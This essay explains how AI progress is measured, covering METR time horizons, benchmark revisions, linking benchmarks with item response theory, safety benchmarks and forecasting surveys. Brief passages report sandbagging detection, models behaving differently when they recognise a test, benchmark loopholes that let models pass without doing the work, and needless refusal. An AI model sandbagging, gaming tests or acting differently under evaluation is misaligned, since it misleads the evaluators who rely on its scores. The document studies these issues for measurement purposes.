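Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*. METR fits *h* and β to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance at tasks of 30 minutes and a 20% chance at tasks of eight hours. If β is 2, the 80% horizon is one hour.

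A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solves another third, and has results that vary from run to run on the rest.

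Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% later. Similarly, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that a model can lower its 80% horizon by improving on tasks that it solves only a fifth of the time.

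Mistakes in fitting the curves also affect the whole series. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves that unintentionally inflated recent models' 50% horizons. Removing it cut those horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less. An analyst who compares one model's horizon from a February 2026 article with another's from an April one is therefore using two slightly different measures.

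### The January 2026 revision

By late 2025 the original suite had too few hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the definitions of 40 existing tasks, so the removals and changes together affected almost a third of the original suite. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

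METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, and very old ones, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
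| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, though the 3.6 minutes for the later GPT-4 falls just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1. Even so, the trend became considerably steeper, because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or 4.0 doublings. On the new suite it was about 59 times, or 5.9 doublings. The two releases were about 21 months apart, so the time per doubling between them falls from just over five months to about three and a half.

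METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. The old estimate implies that the horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year, and the new one implies 6.9-fold. METR attributes the difference to the new tasks, which it thinks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new trend also includes fewer models than the old one, which may have contributed a little.

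The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 rose only from 195.8 to 196.5 days, mostly because of how METR calculated it. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused the old estimates for those models, which kept the early end of the trend line in place. The lower estimates for GPT-4 and the higher ones for later models then roughly offset each other. The line fitted slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the recent part of the trend had become steeper and the early part had not changed.

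METR had also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It could separate the effect of this change from that of the new tasks because it ran some models on several combinations of tasks and software. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new tasks therefore account for most of o3's rise, while the change of software lowered its horizon on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones.

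### The ceiling at 16 hours

The enlarged suite lasted only a few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

The interval is so wide because an evaluator needs failures as well as successes to measure the limit of a model's ability. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. So nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. When METR added the Mythos preview on 8 May, it also posted a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

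The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written shortly before the Mythos result, argues that METR needed tasks of 16 hours to five days and asks why it had added so few. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a five-day task take 20 working days of a skilled professional's time, so 30 such tasks would take 600 days. Some attempts would also fail and give no completion time.

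METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, and relied on estimates for the others. Barry finds that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. About the same share of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three, and if errors are independent, the mean of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. The longest listed tasks are also more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. Barry's best guess is that correcting for these errors would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

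### The November 2026 suite

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026, a second-generation suite called TH2 with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents it as evidence on how far AI could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

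That is about 110 days, which looks like an acceleration compared with the 131 days METR found for models since 2023, but a slowdown compared with its January figure of 89 days for models released since 2024. The tasks have also changed, and in January a much smaller change of tasks moved the doubling time by 34 days. The new figure shows that fast exponential growth has continued on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the pace has changed. Human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the length of a "week-long" task is uncertain too.

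METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether METR could use them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments worse than people did. The designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

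These tasks address the worry that developers' training favours work with checkable answers, but few such tasks exist. Grades such as "borderline above the bar" also don't convert into hours, and they depend on METR's staff keeping the same standard from year to year. If the staff come to expect more of AI, a better design could receive the same grade as a worse one did earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

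Evidence from inside companies suggests the gap is large. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

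These ratios are rough, partly because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability rather than using horizons METR measured. METR's human times also resemble those of a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge, while an employee who knows the software may finish the same job in a fraction of the time. That shortens the internal horizon even if the model does equally well. But this difference in background knowledge would keep the ratio between the two horizons roughly constant, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart. If that holds up over a longer period, the benchmark trend has overstated the pace of progress in real work, as well as its level.

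### What the reanalyses find robust

In autumn 2026, outside analysts recalculated METR's results from its public data on the older suite. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. Including their uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

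The reason is the same one that lets a biased survey measure a change of opinion. Suppose the true horizon is related to the measured one by

$$h_{\text{true}} = c \times h_{\text{measured}}^{\,k}$$

If *k* is 1, every horizon is wrong by the same factor *c*, which cancels when an analyst divides a later horizon by an earlier one, so the doubling time is correct however large *c* is. If *k* is not 1, the error varies with task length, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by *k*. ErnestScribbler suggests a plausible cause, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this can't be tested with the public data. Those professionals would have finished sooner than a typical expert, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. In that case *k* would be above 1, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

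Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They fitted a flexible curve instead, using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

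GPT-4's horizon was 8.5 minutes before the January revision and 3.6 minutes after it. Both readings lie in the flat region, where a small difference in success rates can change the horizon a lot. Part of the jump from 16-fold to 59-fold growth is therefore probably an artefact of measuring ability in minutes in a range where minutes are a poor guide to difficulty.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's method. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track some general ability at software tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes and hours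 are misleading.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four statistical models fit the January data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

All these reanalyses use the tasks METR chose, so they can't show how much the trend would change with different tasks. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for a single horizon, and the January revision shows that this choice can change the doubling time by a fifth. Other fields may also need a different measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of office tasks in which how long a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

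### New benchmarks start low

When a test wears out, researchers usually replace it with one that current models do poorly on, because a test that models already pass can't measure their progress. First scores are therefore low by design, and part of the later rise can come from how the tasks were chosen. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks on any one attempt. The builders let it try each task once and discard the 200 or so that it solves. Its official score on the remaining tasks is zero, but if they ran the same model on them again, it would score about 20%.

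The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection than most because it uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. AI agents attempt the projects, and the score is the share of results that evaluators judge at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the model's launch announcement, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

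A rise of that size can't be chance. Agents now complete, to a professional standard, many projects that no agent could a year earlier. Because people judge the results, the rise is also evidence that agents are improving at work that a program can't grade.

The rise is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. The score went up more than 16-fold, but if the index had started at 10%, it could not have gone up more than tenfold. Percentage points are also misleading. The step from 2.5% to 21% is 18.5 points, slightly less than the 20.3 points from 21% to 41.3%, but in log-odds, the quantity in the exponent of METR's curve, the first step is 2.3 and the second only 1.0. Scores move slowly near the bottom of a test and quickly in the middle, so a sudden jump on a new benchmark may reflect steady improvement in the models.

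The 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work. The index's builders chose the sample of projects, and projects differ greatly in size and price. A client who gave every project to an agent would receive unsatisfactory work more than half the time, and someone would have to check which projects had failed. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which lets a model do more work on each project. If the agents of 2025 had less computing time per project, some of the rise reflects the additional computing time.

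### Which scores reach the public

Because companies choose which results to disclose, even an honest company can inflate its scores. Suppose it tries a model at five settings that are in fact equally good, and each score has a typical random error of 2 points. If it publishes the highest score, that score will be 2.3 points too high on average. This hardly matters for a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, but it could easily reverse the order of two leading models on a nearly saturated test.

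Companies also decide when to stop reporting a test. OpenAI had good reasons to drop SWE-bench Verified, but its later models can be compared with its earlier ones on that test only if someone else runs it.

Independent evaluators avoid the conflict of interest but can't test everything. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, because its staff adapt their software to it, repeat runs that break, and check results by hand for cheating. It gives priority to models whose results will inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes measures others out of curiosity. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Once a model is public, METR publishes every estimate it is confident in, which prevents it from picking favourable results. But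 under this rule the strongest models are the most likely to be missing when a suite is nearly saturated, because METR is least confident in its estimates for them.

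## Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark that lasts two years can still be part of a much longer series if some models have taken both it and its replacement. Their results show how much harder the new test is, so an analyst can compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new one. Linking means using the models or tasks that different tests share to place their scores on one scale.

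### Item response theory

Exam boards have long had a similar problem, because a mark of 70% means less in a year when the paper was easy. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or item, at the same time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the standard versions. In the simplest, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability

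$$P = \sigma(\theta - z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A common extension multiplies ability minus difficulty, θ − *z*, by the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

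Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a program adjusts its estimates of both until the predicted probabilities fit the answers as well as possible. Questions that strong students get wrong receive high difficulty estimates, and students who get those questions right receive high ability estimates. The program can then estimate a new student's ability from their answers to a modest selection of the questions, and different students can answer different ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time in place of an estimated difficulty.

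### Epoch's linking model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of capability, while varied questions give it some sensitivity over a wide range.

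The predicted scores depend only on α(*C* − *D*), so the data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a public version that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65. Only differences between models have a meaning, because zero doesn't mean "none" on these scales, just as it doesn't on the Celsius scale.

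The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores come from Epoch's own runs and others from outside sources, which often tested models in different ways. The fit uses no release dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rises along a fairly straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

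Later models allow a rough check of this trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. If the trend continued from GPT-5 in August 2025, the best model of June 2026 would score about 161. Epoch AI estimates 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released that month, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

The slopes also show how long a benchmark is likely to remain useful. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, leading models would cross that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

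### A worked example

Suppose that an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 2, and the old one has a difficulty of 1. Model X scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Model Y took only the new test and scored 60%. Turning the formula round gives

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

X's result on the old test puts its capability at 1 + ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.10. Its result on the new test gives ½ ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.69, so X's capability is 0.69 below the new test's difficulty, which must be 2.79. Y's capability is ½ ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.20 above that difficulty, which puts Y at 2.99 on the old test's scale even though it never took the old test.

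Now suppose that X had scored 95% on the old test and everything else had stayed the same.

| | X scores 90% on the old test | X scores 95% on the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of X | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Difficulty of the new test | 2.79 | 3.17 |
| Capability of Y | 2.99 | 3.37 |

Y's estimate rises by 0.37 before rounding, although none of Y's answers have changed. At 0.55 units a year, that is about eight months of progress, all from a five-point rise in X's score on a test Y never took. If X's old score had risen from 50% to 55% instead, Y's estimate would have risen by only 0.10. The curve is nearly flat close to the ceiling, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in capability.

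Faulty questions make this worse. If they limit even a perfect model to 92% on the old test, X's 90% is 98% of the achievable score. Correcting for this would raise Y's estimate by 0.80. Averaging over many models removes chance errors but not this one, because the faulty questions lower every strong model's score.

The gap between X and Y is 0.90 units in both columns of the table. A bad link moves all the newer models up or down together, relative to models that took only the old test. On a chart of progress over time, that would look like a sudden jump or a pause when one test replaced the other.

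As a partial safeguard, Epoch's index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for the range of possible scores. It also keeps the more extreme scores of models that qualify, so results near a ceiling still affect the links between benchmarks.

### One number for capability

The formula represents a model's capability as a single number. This is a simplification, since some models are better at programming and others at mathematics. The formula still explains an average of 81% of the variation in models' results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimated capabilities also track METR's time horizons closely (R² = 0.85).

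The errors follow a pattern, however. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the programming advantage persists in recent Claude models, but the deficit in mathematics may be closing. These differences matter when comparing two companies, but they matter less for the overall trend unless the mix of skills changes in both the leading models and the tests at the same time.

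A scale built from other data gives a similar ranking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results on 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks for AI agents and fitted the simplest item response model to them. Across 74 models, the rank correlation with Epoch's index was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics. The two scales share some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, so they are not fully independent. A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the models range from weak to strong, and it doesn't measure the distances between models, which any estimate of the pace of progress depends on.

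Direct tests favour more than one dimension of ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. With one general ability, the statistical model gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one 90% of the time. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 95%. Under every structure, answers to some questions remained related in ways the abilities couldn't explain. Such questions partly repeat each other, so a test that includes them contains less information than its length suggests.

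The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab went further in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) by placing people and AI models on the same scales. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both. The Lab calls its four scales fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Together they predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

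But only 6% of the Lab's table of scores was filled, and repeated runs at first found different sets of scales. The runs agreed only after the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The second assumption makes the results weaker evidence of progress, because it builds some progress into them. With so little data, a single number is a reasonable way to compare AI models with one another, but not with people.

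### Enough shared models

In the worked example, the link depended entirely on X. A good link needs several models that score in the middle range on both tests. These can be hard to find, because a model that scores 50% on an old test may score close to zero on a much harder successor. Researchers therefore often connect old and new tests through a chain of intermediate ones, and errors accumulate along the chain. If four links have independent errors of 0.1 units each, typically, the combined error is typically 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress.

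The links seem strong enough for recent years. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. Changing that threshold hardly affected the estimates, though lowering it produced more outliers. Using a benchmark other than WinoGrande to fix the scale also made little difference.

Estimates for the early years are less certain. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowers the trend from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower then, or the old and new benchmarks may be poorly linked, and the data are too sparse to tell which. In replies to the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch says it left out the older models because such noisy estimates could mislead. Even GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1 on the current index, almost three times as wide as that of o3, released in April 2025.

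Epoch AI refits the whole index when new scores arrive, so a model's value may change even if nobody has tested it again. Comparisons should therefore use values from the same version of the index.

### The choice of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. But leaving out benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most of them share, and the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If AI has improved more slowly at other work, every random subset would overstate general progress.

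Companies could also inflate the trend by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues took benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared those on which at least one leading developer had published a score with those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, so the difference may be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison involved only 19 benchmarks, and a published score is a crude sign that a company has trained for a test.

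### The difficulty of new benchmarks

A new benchmark is hardest to place on the scale just after its release, when most models score close to zero. If a model with a capability of 3 scores 2% on a test with a slope of 2, the test's estimated difficulty is 4.95. If the model scores 4%, the estimate is 4.59. Two lucky answers in a hundred therefore move the estimate by 0.36 units, almost as much as the five-point change near the ceiling.

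Ho and colleagues think that their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. This has little effect on the capability trend, because the same models have informative scores on other tests. But a forecast of when models will reach 50% on a new test could be much too late. An overestimate of 0.36 units would delay the predicted date by about eight months.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

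Even if all the links are sound, the scale may not measure the pace of progress. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that this equal spacing comes from the curve the index assumes. Benchmark scores alone mostly show which model is better. The formula converts them into distances by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, with only the position and slope varying. If the curves can have different shapes, the scores determine only the order of the models.

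Ho and colleagues' own checks support part of this objection. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. In the worked example, a straight line as steep as the curve is at its midpoint would make X's change from 90% to 95% raise Y by 0.10 units, not 0.37. The size of a link made near a ceiling therefore depends partly on which shape the analyst chooses. For scores in the middle range, the two shapes give similar answers.

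The essay's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress slowed while new tests became better at detecting small differences, progress could still look steady unless the assumed curve was right. The essay gives this as a reason to doubt that Epoch's index and METR's time horizons confirm each other when both show progress speeding up in 2024.

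That acceleration is one of the main findings from the linked scale. In the paper, the rate of improvement nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, compares leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with leading non-reasoning models. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

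Weak early links probably can't explain the whole difference. Even if GPT-4 belongs at the bottom of its interval and GPT-4.5 at the top, the rise between them was less than 10 points a year. A change in the kind of benchmark is still a possible explanation, since many recent tests consist of problems with checkable answers, and reasoning models are especially strong on these. Leading models have clearly kept improving quickly since 2024, but it is less certain that their general capability is improving about twice as fast as before.

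### From capability to risk

The simplest way to apply linking to risk is to link only benchmarks that test dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw, and concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks. This index can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether cyber skills are growing faster than other skills over the long run, because Epoch scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

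A model's behaviour is harder to put on a scale than its skills. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, using answers from up to 192 models. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others cover refusal of harmless requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. The researchers then examined how many underlying traits could explain the results for the 134 models with complete scores.

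A single trait accounted for 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data badly. Three traits, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on the test of needless refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. An overall safety score would therefore depend heavily on how many tests of each kind it contained, and a developer could raise it by making a model refuse more requests, harmful or not. A monitor would do better to keep a separate series for each trait, though the number of traits is not settled, since one of the statistical checks favoured two.

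The same methods allow repeated testing with far fewer questions. Three fixed sets of 25 questions were enough to estimate all three traits. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model could replace the whole test, a reduction of 97 to 99%.

Item response models can also help to detect sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is being tested. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only in parts of it. Models told to be cautious only in parts passed hard questions while failing easier ones. This unlikely pattern exposed at least 80% of such cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Uniform caution produces no such pattern, so detecting it requires an earlier result from the same model.

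The study compares models with one another and doesn't build a series over time. Such a series would be most fragile at low failure rates, where differences matter most for safety. A model that complies with one harmful request in 100 is ten times as dangerous, other things being equal, as one that complies with one in 1,000. On a test with 500 such requests, the first would comply with about five, while the second would more often than not get a perfect score. Both scores are close to the ceiling, where the worked example showed that links are weakest.

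Linking also assumes that a model behaves the same way on both tests. Suppose the two benchmarks in the worked example measured refusal of harmful requests, and X recognised the older, well-known one as a test. If this raised X's score on it from 90% to 95%, the new benchmark would seem harder than it is. Y and every later model placed through that link would then appear 0.37 units safer than they are.

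## What fixed questions fail to ask

Linking can keep a series going when its tests change, but it can't bring in a risk that nobody was measuring. This gap in coverage is the basis of the main argument for opportunistic sources, which has four steps:

1. People write the questions for fixed instruments in advance.
2. Some important risks are ones the writers did not foresee, or turn up in a different form from the one they had in mind.
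3. Fixed instruments therefore miss those risks.
4. News, incident reports and company disclosures can register them, because nobody has to define an event before reporting it.

People do write the questions in advance, though a monthly panel such as LEAP can respond to events much faster than an annual survey. The other steps are less certain, and the forecasts and incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a good test of them.

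### How one year's questions aged

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts therefore reflect the views of people who already expected rapid progress.

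| Question for the end of 2025 | At time of survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
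| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, except for Cybench. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the true starting point. The old figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest is because revenue grew faster than forecast, by 4.8-fold.

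A panel can ask the right question and still get wrong forecasts. The revenue question covered the right quantity, so comparing the forecasts with the result showed how far informed people had underestimated AI sales. A news story about booming sales could not have shown this. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it.

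Other questions lost some of their meaning before the year was over. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right largely because it mixed the two groups. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, never got more than about 19% from o3.

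The Cybench starting point was wrong for a different reason. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last OSWorld scores in the table come from largely different tests.

The survey's questions about danger depended on OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which ran from "low" to "critical" in several categories. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, would rise from "medium" to "high". In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns. The survey's organisers had to void the question, so the survey could no longer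 show whether models had become dangerously persuasive that year.

The same revision changed how OpenAI rated chemical and biological risks. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question about those risks too, but Epoch AI's final table counts it as a "yes". The median respondent had given that result a 30% chance. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition of "high", which includes helping people with only basic training to create a chemical or biological threat. A question can therefore still be resolved after the rating system behind it changes, if someone can still apply the old definition.

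### Two near misses in LEAP

LEAP's question about release restrictions shows how an event can fall just outside the resolution criteria. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The US export-control directive against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not resolve the question, because those models were already public.

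Some panellists had anticipated this form of intervention. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected a restriction to come late argued that governments usually regulate how a technology is deployed and used, rather than whether a company may release it. They were right about the government's behaviour in June, but they could express that view in the forecast only by giving a later date. An analyst who saw only the dates could easily have concluded that these panellists expected governments to do little.

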